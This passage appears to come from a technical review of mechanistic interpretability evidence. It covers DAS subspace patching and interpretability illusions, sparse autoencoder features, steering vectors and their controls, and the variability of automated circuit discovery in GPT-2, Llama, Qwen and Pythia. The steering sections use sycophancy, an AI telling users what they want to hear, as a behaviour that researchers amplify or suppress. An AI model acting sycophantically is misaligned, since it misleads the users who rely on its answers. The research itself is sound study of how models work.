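Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their objections concern the test, the evidence and what counts as an explanation.

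Their technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can also eliminate most of a good direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues had used a toy network that turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. Everyone agrees that the third coordinate carries the signal. But removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and patching along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect.

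The 20% comes from leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling it would make the loss larger, but if we work it out, patching along the rescaled remainder, $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, restores the full effect. In a network with a single output number, the rescaled remainder of any direction restores the full effect, including that of the illusory one, so we can't use the toy network to judge the test. Makelov and colleagues used the rescaled version in GPT-2, where the test did separate the two directions, at 13.5% against 127.5%.

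Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues consider this a null result, since they see IIA values around 85% in their own work. They also point out that a large percentage change in the logit difference can correspond to a tiny change in probability. For example, if the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. That is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2's usual margin on this task is about 3.5 logits, so losing nearly half of it is a real shift. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three contributions of this size would change the answer.

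On factual recall, the reply's argument is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction needs to match only the trivial algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", and it may well not work for any other fact.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call a representation. Wu and colleagues see the toy network as copying its input in two ways, as in $x - x + x$, and regard the second copy as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the "illusory" direction looks like the faithful one after a rotation of the toy network's hidden layer, and that the real MLP might hold two subspaces that both carry the position and cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, because their account predicts such a pair in practically every MLP between two communicating components,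 and because the pair doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned.

The choice between these readings matters less than it seems for a claim about how GPT-2 small does the task, because on either one the layer's net contribution doesn't push the model toward its answer in an ordinary run. The claim that this MLP direction gives the Name Movers the position of the repeated name is false if the direction is dormant, and badly incomplete if something cancels its effect.

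The two groups also agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 70% for one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They traced the rise in IIA to layer 8's attention block, but no single head in it scored above 0%, and the S-Inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 together stayed below 20%. At least by this measure, the position can be read from one direction only after several heads add their outputs together.

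### How much of the work does the map do?

The dormant direction passed under a fairly strict rule, since DAS may only rotate the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for the task would pass if there were no such rule, and their experiments also covered rules between these two extremes.

They compared three kinds of map from activations to variables. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and only chooses which ones to swap. The next is a rotation, as in ordinary DAS. The most flexible is a small reversible neural network. These maps correspond, respectively, to the beliefs that networks store information in separate neurons, along directions, or in any arrangement.

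One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike in being equal or unequal. With rotations, the variables for "this pair is equal" were easy to find in the first layer of a small perceptron and much harder to find in the third. With the flexible map, the fit was close to perfect in every layer. The difference between layers therefore depended on the kind of map used, and doesn't by itself show that the network computes the equalities early and then combines them into its answer. The flexible map also scored over 80% on an untrained perceptron.

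An untrained network can score this well because its activations still contain the input in scrambled form. A flexible enough map, even a reversible one, can unscramble them, compute the variable, and write back whatever activation leads to the required output. The test then measures what the map can compute from the network's activations. A less flexible map depends more on what the network has learned. In the largest language model tested on IOI, maps of one or two layers fitted almost perfectly only after the model had some training, while an eight-layer map did so before any training.

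The claim therefore depends heavily on the limit placed on the map. "The model stores the order of the names here" rests on both the patching result and the assumption that the model stores such things along straight directions. Without that assumption, the same measurements no longer support the claim. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes, small classifiers trained to read information out of activations, and never settled it. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task itself.

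Testing on new data helps with only one of the two problems. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA on IOI was low, so it had been relying on particular names. But Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still worked on new names. A direction can generalize because the network's wiring allows the same detour on every prompt.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

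DAS starts from a variable that somebody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to list the variables without being told what to look for. An SAE is a second network that rebuilds an activation $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalizes using many directions at once, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. Researchers call each direction with its strength a latent or feature, and give it a name after looking at the text that activates it. The full set is the dictionary.

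Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the common hope that a big enough dictionary would contain the network's true basic units. They trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on the residual stream in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, then moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activation improved, the feature had added new information. If it got worse, the feature had duplicated information the smaller dictionary already contained.

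In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) had no close match in the smallest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) gives the share as about a third. One of the 657 responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary point in quite different directions. The share depends on the cutoff for a close match, which Leask and colleagues set at a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for another model. Between dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features matched, so the mismatch comes mainly from the difference in size.

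Larger dictionaries also contain features that look like combinations. If a network represents three colors and three shapes, six features would cover them, but the penalty is lower with nine, one for each colored shape, because only one has to be active at a time. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the feature directions themselves. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much is missing from these lists of parts.

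A claim like "GPT-2 small has an Einstein feature" is therefore more detailed than the evidence supports. The evidence supports only the claim that a dictionary of this size has one, and a smaller dictionary might describe the same activations with "scientist" and "German" features. A missing feature is even weaker evidence about what the model represents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialized feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so the general feature can be inactive while its information is present. However, Leask and colleagues measured how well dictionaries rebuild activations, not how the features affect outputs, and a feature can be an arbitrary unit and still be useful for changing behavior.

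When intervening on a feature, replacing the activation with the SAE's edited copy discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change, $h' = h + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$. This edit has the same form as a patch along one direction, with the SAE's encoder determining the amount, so it can mislead in the same way. If the amount tracks something that doesn't affect the output (disconnected) and $d_i$ is a direction that can affect the output but is normally inactive (dormant), the edit will work even though the explanation is wrong.

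### Checking the natural pathway

By itself, a successful direction patch supports the claim that, on the tested prompts, giving the direction at that site its value from another prompt changes the output as if the variable had changed. This claim is very specific about location and may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. The patch doesn't establish that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. That conclusion also requires what Lin and Liu call "pathway exclusivity", the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant route.

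Natural-pathway tests check that assumption by following the signal through an ordinary run. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small passes these tests. Without any patch, the activation along it differs clearly between the two orders of the names. The S-Inhibition heads write to it. It lies close to the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention, which Makelov and colleagues computed separately, using the heads' weights and activations (the cosine similarity is 0.78, where random directions would give about 0.03). Swapping the direction has a similar effect to swapping the whole residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions at bottlenecks like the residual stream, because everything earlier components contribute at a given position has to pass through it, so nothing can go around the patch.

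Given those results, it is reasonable to claim that GPT-2 small carries the order of the names roughly along this direction, at the last token after layer 8. "Roughly" is needed because the two directions are about 39 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.78), and patching along either one removes more than 100% of the logit difference. The tests don't determine whether one of these two directions, or another near them, is the right one.

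They also don't show that the direction carries only the order of the names. Testing that would require patching the direction between prompts that have the same name order but differ in other ways, and measuring behaviors other than this task. If those patches changed any behavior, the direction would also be carrying other information.

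## What does successful steering show?

Patching a direction gives it the value it had on another prompt, so the two prompts determine the size of the change. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, at a strength the researcher chooses, so the resulting activations can fall outside the range the model produces by itself. A steering vector can therefore work well and still be poor evidence about how the model produces the behavior without intervention.

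### How researchers build a steering vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of examples that differ in the behavior of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behavior and personality. For each of 250 questions, Braun appended the answer that shows the behavior and recorded the residual stream at the answer token in layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, then did the same with the opposite answer. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the two activations for question $i$, the steering vector is their average difference,

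$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+-h_i^-\right)$$

and steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. Subtraction removes what the two examples in a pair share, such as the question, and averaging washes out differences that vary from pair to pair. Anything else that consistently accompanies the behavior in the examples stays in the vector.

Suppose that a vector built from sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, makes a model more sycophantic. A researcher might then make any of three claims:

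- **Control:** adding the vector makes the model more sycophantic.
- **Uniqueness:** no other direction does this.
- **Use:** the model relies on this direction when it is sycophantic without any intervention.

A steering experiment directly tests whether a direction can control the model's behavior. To test whether it is the only direction that can, the researcher has to try others. To test whether the model itself uses that direction, the researcher has to compare the steered run with what the model does on its own.

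### How reliably does steering work?

Even control depends on the behavior and the readout. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength using one set of two-choice questions, then tested them on another. On the second set, steering shifted the targeted answer's probability in the intended direction by an average of 0.124, almost exactly as much as on the first.

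The results in free text were less consistent. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for each behavior. Sycophancy rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. So Raj's vectors control which answer a model picks on questions about hallucination, but the claim "this vector controls hallucination" is too broad. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that several steering methods brought no improvement in many models.

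Averages also hide the questions on which steering backfires. Across 36 sets of questions, Braun found that steering backfired less often in sets where the individual differences $h_i^+-h_i^-$ pointed in similar directions, and in sets where the two groups of activations overlapped less along $v$. For the behaviors that were hardest to steer, the differences were widely scattered, so their average described few of them well.

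Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as how fast the logit difference rises with steering strength. Their best predictor of it was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of $v$ divided by the spread of activations within the two groups, which had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. They also made artificial activations with a known "true" direction, and there the ratio closely tracked how well $v$ recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91).

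This correlation gives researchers an easy way to predict whether a vector will work. It is weaker evidence about what the model uses, because the artificial data was built to contain a true direction and a language model may not have one. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that the separation might have no role in the model's computation. Part of the correlation may reflect the size of the added vectors, because the easily steered behaviors in Braun's data had larger activation differences and Braun added each average difference at its full length.

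### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behavior can never single out one steering vector, because infinitely many others have the same effect. For a small change, adding $\alpha v$ shifts the output logits by about $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) records how much each logit changes per unit of change in each coordinate of the activation. The null space of $J$ contains every vector $v_0$ for which $Jv_0=0$. For any such vector,

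$$J(v+v_0)=Jv$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect to a first approximation, even though they point in different directions.

The algebra is right, but it requires $J$ to have a nonzero vector in its null space. In the models they tested, $J$ has more than 100,000 rows, one for every token in the vocabulary, and only 2,048 or 4,096 columns. A matrix of this shape normally has only the zero vector in its null space. Steering takes place in the residual stream, which, unlike the MLP neurons of GPT-2 small, is not guaranteed to have directions with no effect.

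Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that outputs respond to only a small number of directions, and they support this by measuring activations. Over 200 prompts, activations varied appreciably along about 60 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. This shows how activations vary on ordinary prompts, but not which changes to them would leave the output the same. If each prompt supplied one activation, 200 prompts couldn't have shown variation along more than 200 dimensions in any network. An approximate version of the argument is more plausible, because outputs probably respond only weakly to some directions, and adding one of those to $v$ would make little difference.

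#### Testing the equivalence

In their main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for formality, sentiment, truthfulness, politeness and agreeableness. They generated text with each vector $v$ and with $v+v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random vector perpendicular to $v$, and had classifiers score the trait. Scores under the two vectors mostly differed negligibly. When they varied the type of prompt, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which they attribute to noisier classifiers.

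How much this shows depends on the lengths of the two vectors. The added vector had length 1, but the paper doesn't give the length of $v$. If $v$ had length 10, $v+v_\perp$ would point less than 6 degrees away from it, and similar scores would be expected. The paper also doesn't report how much steering changed each trait compared with no steering. If steering barely changed a trait, the two vectors would look equivalent because both had little effect.

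Another result raises the same worry. Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted a vector as a principal component, the axis along which data vary most. It pointed almost opposite to $v$ yet had similar effects. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they may have flipped it before steering. If they did, they steered with nearly the same vector twice. If they didn't, then under their linear approximation the two vectors can have similar effects only when both effects are about zero.

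Their most informative data are on the logits, where they used a $v_\perp$ with the same length as $v$. If most directions had no effect, adding $v_\perp$ should hardly have changed the logits. But in Qwen it shifted them 85% to 105% as much as $v$ did, depending on the trait, and in Llama 54% to 84% as much.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead compare this shift with the gap between steering with $v$ and steering with a random vector of the same length. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen, and they take a ratio below 1 to mean that orthogonal additions are less disruptive. But adding $v_\perp$ moves the activation by one length of $v$, while switching from $v$ to a random vector moves it by about $\sqrt2$ lengths, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. If only distance mattered, the ratio would be about 0.71. Llama's ratios of 0.47 to 0.68 are lower,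 so something besides distance matters in that model, but the orthogonal vector still had a considerable effect in both models.

### Comparing a vector with other directions

Better evidence that the steering vector for a behavior isn't unique comes from Braun, who built vectors for the same behavior from seven kinds of prompt, for example with and without explicit instructions. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well.

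In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how the effect of steering depends on direction. They built a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and compared it with 960 other directions at the same layer. They set the strength of each to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, then grouped the directions by cosine similarity to the steering vector.

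| Average cosine with the steering vector | Effect, as a share of the steering vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction matters, since steering in the opposite direction reverses the effect. But a direction whose cosine with the steering vector is 0.30, more than 70 degrees away, still has almost three quarters of its effect, and directions at right angles to it have over a quarter. If effects were linear, the effects at right angles would average to zero, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after the main experiment, on one behavior and one layer, and pooled directions made in three ways, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

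The profile also shows that a steering vector can easily outperform a random control. Nearly all random directions have a cosine close to zero with the steering vector, so the comparison leaves out the directions that would have a similar effect. A stricter control rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within pairs. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of these shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, but all four had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they pointed in largely the same direction.

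Raj used both kinds of control, along with random directions matched for their effect on unrelated prompts. The average effect was close to zero for all three, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. This is good evidence that not just any disturbance of the same size would produce the same effect. However, the shuffled vectors' near-zero average is weaker evidence than it looks, because each one is as likely to point against the real vector as along it, so strong effects in both directions would cancel out. Raj concludes that the effect is specific to the learned directions, but does not conclude that any of them is the model's unique representation of the behavior.

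### Steering outside the model's usual range

Even if many vectors steer a model successfully, one of them could still be the vector the model uses. But steering may push activations to places the model never reaches by itself, which is one reason to doubt that a given vector is the one it uses. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any real prompt produces. An exact match is a very strict standard, however, because prompts form a countable list while activations vary continuously, so almost any edit would fail to meet it.

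A more useful question is how far steering moves activations away from their natural values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions like "What is four days after Monday?", where the activations lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line between two points on the curve produced outputs unlike the model's ordinary ones, while steering along the curve kept them closer. But even when the outputs are unnatural, later layers may still read the direction in the normal way, depending on what they do with the edited value.

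### An edit that the model computes from

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a task that let them check this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves and write down the current state after each one. A state consists of a visible value, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The model writes down both, but it can work out the hidden bit only by tracking the sequence. The task had two versions, with different rules for updating the bit.

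Researchers edited the layer 12 activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. They added the average difference between activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 dimensions (a rank-16 edit), and left the written token unchanged. If later layers compute from this activation, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80% of test items in one version and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces.

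Fine-tuning on written states was necessary. The original model and a copy trained only on final answers stayed at chance, even though a simple classifier could read the bit perfectly from the same token in all three models. The main result also held in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

An edit might produce the expected bit only because it pushes the model towards a particular answer. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and swapped the next move for one that should lead to the opposite bit. For example, suppose the edit changes the current bit from 1 to 0, move A keeps the bit, and move B flips it. A model that uses the edited bit should output 0 after A and 1 after B, whereas a model that was only pushed towards 0 would output 0 after both.

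| What the edit does | Next bit after A | Next bit after B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes the model towards answering 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the state the model computes from | 0 | 1 |
| Makes the model compute from the old state and invert the result | 0 | 1 |

The model's answers changed with the move. The answer that fitted the actual move beat the answer that fitted the other move by 57 percentage points in one version of the task and 68 in the other, which rules out a steering effect that pushes toward the same answer whatever the move. Shih and colleagues also pasted in activations from other runs in which the next bit had come out differently. The model followed the current move on 80% and 90% of items, so it wasn't copying the continuation from those runs.

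Neither control rules out the last row of the table, in which the edit inverts the result. In these tasks, changing the current bit changes the next one for every move, so inverting the result gives the same output as computing with the edited bit. A move that reset the bit to 0 would distinguish the two accounts, because a model computing with the edited bit would output 0 and a model inverting the result would output 1. The simpler account is that the model reads the edited bit, and some evidence about the path of the edit's effect supports it. In the version with 80% agreement, cutting one attention connection, from the edited token to the place where the model works out the next bit, removed 94% of the edit's effect.

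When that connection was cut and no edit was made, however, the model still got the next bit right about 80% of the time. This suggests that it can also get the information another way in an ordinary run. The experiment supports the claim that the model can compute from this activation, and does so after an edit, more strongly than the claim that the model depends on the activation.

### When a vector works but doesn't restore the natural state

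Shih and colleagues also tried function vectors, a conventional steering method, on the version with 80% agreement. This method produced the target bit on 64% of new examples, not far below the other edit's rate. But the cosine similarity between the two edits was only about 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the other edit used. Later layers might turn one edit into something like the other, but the similar behavior was not evidence that the edits made similar changes where they were applied.

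They then tested function vectors on two ordinary language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt gives ten example pairs, such as "dog" and "perro", followed by a new word. A shuffled prompt mismatches these pairs, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs, on correct prompts, of the few attention heads that best restore the task. The researchers add it at the last token of a shuffled prompt.

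If the vector recreates the state that a correct prompt produces, then copying in the correct prompt's own activation at that layer should also work, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. The table gives the gain from each intervention on 64 new prompts per model, as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

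| Change at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| *Other vectors, as long as the function vector* | | |
| This prompt's natural change | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for the other task | 67% | −3% |
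| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

Both predictions failed. At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. When scaled to natural size, they had almost no effect.

The comparison vectors also had different effects in the two models. In Llama, only the function vector for translation had a large effect. In Qwen, the vector for the wrong task worked at least as well as the vector for the right one, so that result doesn't support a claim specifically about a past-tense direction.

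These results show that a vector can work without recreating the natural activation at the layer where researchers add it. They are weaker evidence that the vector is unrelated to how the model does the task. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at earlier layers than the heads that supplied them, so there was little reason to expect the model to have such a vector there already. It would be fairer to test natural-size vectors at the layers where those heads write. The one-layer patch may also have failed simply because the earlier tokens still contained the shuffled examples, which later attention heads could read, undoing a single correction.

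Further tests narrow down what the vectors do. Shih and colleagues added a vector and subtracted it some layers later, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed from it. For all 14 vectors they tried, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, so the model hadn't quickly converted it into a change that could sustain the effect without it. In another test, the prompt changed which of two labels stood for the right answer. The unsteered models mostly followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not, so the vector isn't a general signal to give the right answer.

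Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, and chose those settings because steering worked well there. The task, layer and steering strength all differ between Qwen and Llama, so the contrast in specificity may come from those differences rather than from the models.

### The finest claim that steering supports

Without further controls, a successful experiment supports the claim that, on the tested prompts, adding this vector at this layer and strength changes this readout by a measured amount. The claim should include the strength, preferably as a multiple of the natural change or of the typical length of the residual stream, which is how Raj reports it. A raw coefficient such as 15 means little for another layer or model.

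Comparing a steering vector with others of equal norm allows a more specific claim about direction. If the others fail, the effect depends on more than the vector's length. Vectors built for other tasks are better controls than random ones, as Qwen's results show. If they work too, the claim has to cover the whole group of vectors. Even if all of them fail, untested directions close to the original may work just as well.

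A natural-scale control helps test whether the model could be using the direction at that layer. If a vector works at a size the model reaches by itself, that removes one objection to the claim that the model could be using it. A failure is harder to interpret, so researchers should also test a patch of the full natural activation. If the patch fails too, as it did in both of Shih and colleagues' models, a natural-sized change at that one place isn't enough in any case, so the vector's failure isn't evidence against that vector in particular.

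Changing the operation that follows an edit tests what the edited value represents for the rest of the network. The test needs a task with a known rule, so that the same edit has a different predicted result under each operation. Ideally, one of the operations erases the value. Few of the behaviors people steer have such a rule. Sycophancy, for example, has no known rule that gives the model's next state, so steering experiments can usually show only that the edit controls sycophancy, with some evidence about direction.

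## Do repeated analyses find the same circuit?

The experiments in the last four sections started from something a researcher had already chosen, such as a group of neurons, a pair of heads or a direction. Researchers often use a program to find a whole circuit, and the result depends on how they set it up. If two competent researchers get different circuits for the same behavior, calling one of them "the circuit" goes beyond what the experiment can show.

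Explanations that people work out by hand can conflict too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly correct, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly.

### How a program finds a circuit

The best-known program is ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It automates the kind of search that Wang and colleagues did by hand for IOI:

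1. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that can read its output.
2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted prompt that lacks the cue for the right answer.
3. Choose an edge and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. If the model's output barely changes, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, keep it.
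5. Go on until every edge has had its turn. The edges that remain are the circuit.

"Barely" has an exact meaning. Let $p$ be the full model's probabilities for the next token and $p_C$ the probabilities when only the edges in $C$ carry their normal values. ACDC removes edge $e$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{C\setminus\{e\}})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_C)<\tau$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The analyst chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller and less accurate circuit. Because ACDC tests each edge in the graph that remains at that point, it may keep an edge only because it has already removed another that could replace it.

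Testing edges one at a time is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once and keeps the highest-scoring edges. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs.

Researchers commonly score a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers:

$$100\times\frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}$$

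A score of 100% means the circuit matches the model. Above 100%, the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the model does, and below zero it favors the wrong one.

### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on choices that look minor. The analyst must choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or edges, what to replace their values with, which token positions to ablate, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier papers on circuits each used a different combination of these choices.

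The IOI circuit's 87% comes from one such combination. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with their averages and took account of token positions. When Miller and colleagues changed those choices, the same circuit scored above 100% under some combinations and below 0% under others. The median was well above 100% when they tested the edges at the positions Wang and colleagues had specified, which is the test closest to the original hypothesis.

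A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives a score of 146%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 1,538%, because the second prompt scores 3,000%. Miller and colleagues found single IOI prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore come from a circuit whose logit difference is far above the full model's on some prompts and below it on others.

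Sometimes the replacement values introduce a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resampling, the circuit scored 0%, although guessing would be right a third of the time. The donor prompts always named an athlete from a different sport, so the ablated parts of the model supplied that sport instead.

Miller and colleagues found a case where zero ablation and resampling give different circuits and both are right. They used a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program instead of trained, and that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit under that method, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge is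 left out. Earlier researchers had tested three discovery methods based on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes, but they were perfect when compared with the resampling circuit.

Which circuit is best for a set of prompts depends on the ablation and metric the analyst chooses, so a claim that doesn't name both is too vague to check.

### The same task with different words

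Scores can vary while the circuit stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues asked whether the mechanism differs when the circuits do. They kept the task and the discovery method fixed and changed only how common the words were.

In the copying task, a model is given five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and it should output the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They did three runs per condition on each model, with newly drawn words each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

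In the smallest model, two circuits from the same band shared 79% of the edges that appeared in either one, compared with 39% in the largest model. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, and this gap was statistically reliable in every model. In the larger models, circuits for rarer words also had more edges. Anyone who compared only the graphs might conclude that these models have a separate mechanism for rare words.

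The circuits' performance suggests that edges found in only one word-frequency band, such as rare words, help almost as much with words in other bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and tested the result on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was 81% to 97% of the benefit to the edges' own band.

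Whole circuits transferred well too, but not equally in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, with 75 more circuits, edges again transferred broadly between bands, but the asymmetry was mostly reversed.

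#### What the circuits share

A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This is the main evidence for one mechanism behind many circuits, but no single circuit has to contain the whole core, because different edges can come from different sets of three circuits. The edges found in all five circuits recover much less, from 71% of circuit accuracy in the smallest model down to 14% in the largest, Pythia-1.4B.

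Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped residual streams between bands at the last token, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped-in stream at least 94% of the time. They read this as causal evidence that the bands' representations are interchangeable. But they report the swap at the layer where it works best, which is the last layer or close to it. By then the stream may hold little besides the answer, and swapping in a different answer would change the output however the model computed it, so the transfer of edges is better evidence.

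#### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its components, including edges the discovery program rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges. For the edges common to all five conditions, keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%.

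The looser test is valid, but it supports a coarser claim, that the chosen components, with all their outputs intact, are nearly enough for the task. It doesn't show that the connections drawn between them are enough, and here they plainly weren't. Readers can't correct for this by lowering the score, because the error can go in either direction. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they tested edges.

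#### Could the tests have detected a difference?

Finding no separate mechanisms is weak evidence that none exist if the tests would have missed them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case in which two mechanisms exist. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. One cue means the model has to find the answer earlier in the prompt, and the other means it has to ignore the prompt and give an answer it memorized in training. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, ablation confirmed that looking up the answer depended on attention heads and recalling a memorized one depended on MLPs.

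The same discovery and transfer tests separated the two rules in all six. Circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is an easy case because the two rules use different kinds of components. The result shows that the tests can detect two separate mechanisms, but it isn't evidence that they would detect one mechanism with small adjustments for rare words.

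Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones. The estimate is approximate because the 15 comparisons for each model share circuits and data. In every model, the test showed that band-specific edges helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points.

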